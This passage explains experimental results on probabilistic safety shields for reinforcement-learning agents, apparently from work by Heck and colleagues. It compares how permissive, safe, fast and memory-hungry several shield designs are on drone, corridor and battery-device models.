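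Memory mattered a lot in that model, since the memoryless shield allowed only 23.9%. Memory made little difference for the battery-powered device, and the memoryless shield was the most permissive of the three with a limit of 0.2.

The constructed shields were not always more permissive than the additive one. With a limit of 0.2, the additive shield happened to be safe in three cases where it also allowed clearly more:

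| Drone model and agent | Additive threshold | Constructed offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, timid | 0.014 (100%) | 0.011 (85.5%) | 0.001 (64.0%) |
| Smaller, random | 0.052 (83.9%) | 0.000 (72.2%) | 0.027 (81.2%) |
| Larger, greedy | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.200 (74.3%) | 0.000 (16.0%) |

Without a shield, the timid agent had a risk of 0.014, far below the limit, yet the offline shield still blocked about one in seven of its choices. For the random agent, the offline shield allowed only the safest actions, probably because an agent acting at random rarely repeats a long path, so the recorded paths were of little use in later runs. The memoryless shield, which doesn't depend on the path, did better. In the larger drone model, the offline shield reached the risk limit but allowed fewer choices than the additive shield did at lower risk. Its early additions may have taken up risk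 that later ones could have used better.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields did poorly. For every model, agent and limit, the pessimistic shield was practically as strict as a shield that allows only the safest actions. The optimistic shield often broke the limit. With the random agent in the corridor, it allowed practically every action, and the agent's violation probability was about 0.73 even with a limit of 0.05.

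The factor p<sub>k</sub> in the formulas explains both results. If an agent chooses at random between four actions, any particular path has a probability of less than one in a million after ten steps. A choice that is certain to cause a crash then adds less than a millionth to the optimistic shield's sum. Avoiding a crash also adds almost nothing to the pessimistic shield's sum, so the agent can hardly ever reach the required amount by being careful late in the run.

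The figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while a model checker computed the others without a time limit. The simulated figures are therefore probably too low for the battery-powered device. The optimistic shield allowed practically all of the greedy agent's choices there, but the simulations gave a violation probability of about 0.16 instead of 0.479. The online shield's 0.062 may also leave out violations after step 50, but Heck and colleagues prove separately that this shield keeps to the risk limit.

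### Speed, memory and data

With episodes of 50 steps, the online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, including the time for the simulation. The offline shield handled 1,600 to 2,300 and the memoryless one 1,200 to 2,500. Longer episodes slow the online shield because it evaluates longer paths. In the smaller drone model, the online shield's speed fell from 2,200 choices per second with episodes of 10 steps to 300 with episodes of 200. Even 300 per second would be fast enough for a robot that makes a few decisions per second.

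The constructed shields needed at most 432 megabytes of extra memory. The amount depends more on how many different situations the agent encounters than on the size of the model. For example, the model with 87,000 states needed less than the one with 1,859. A memoryless shield, which doesn't use paths, can need much less memory. For the battery-powered device, it took 27 megabytes, while the offline shield took 391.

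Heck and colleagues built each offline shield from a million recorded steps, but far fewer would usually have been enough. With a limit of 0.2, in most cases the share of allowed choices was close to its final value after 40,000 steps, or 800 episodes. The main exception was the greedy agent in the smaller drone model.

All of these shields require the exact transition probabilities of the whole MDP. Heck and colleagues expect that a smaller safety-relevant model would also work, but they have not yet shown which guarantees would still hold.

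The agents in these experiments had also finished learning, so the results don't show how well an agent can learn with such a shield. An agent's probabilities change during training, so it may seldom repeat a recorded path with exactly the same choices. And risky choices from an early, poor policy would keep taking up part of the limit after the agent had stopped making them. A designer could deal with these outdated choices by periodically discarding the shield and building a new one from recent episodes.
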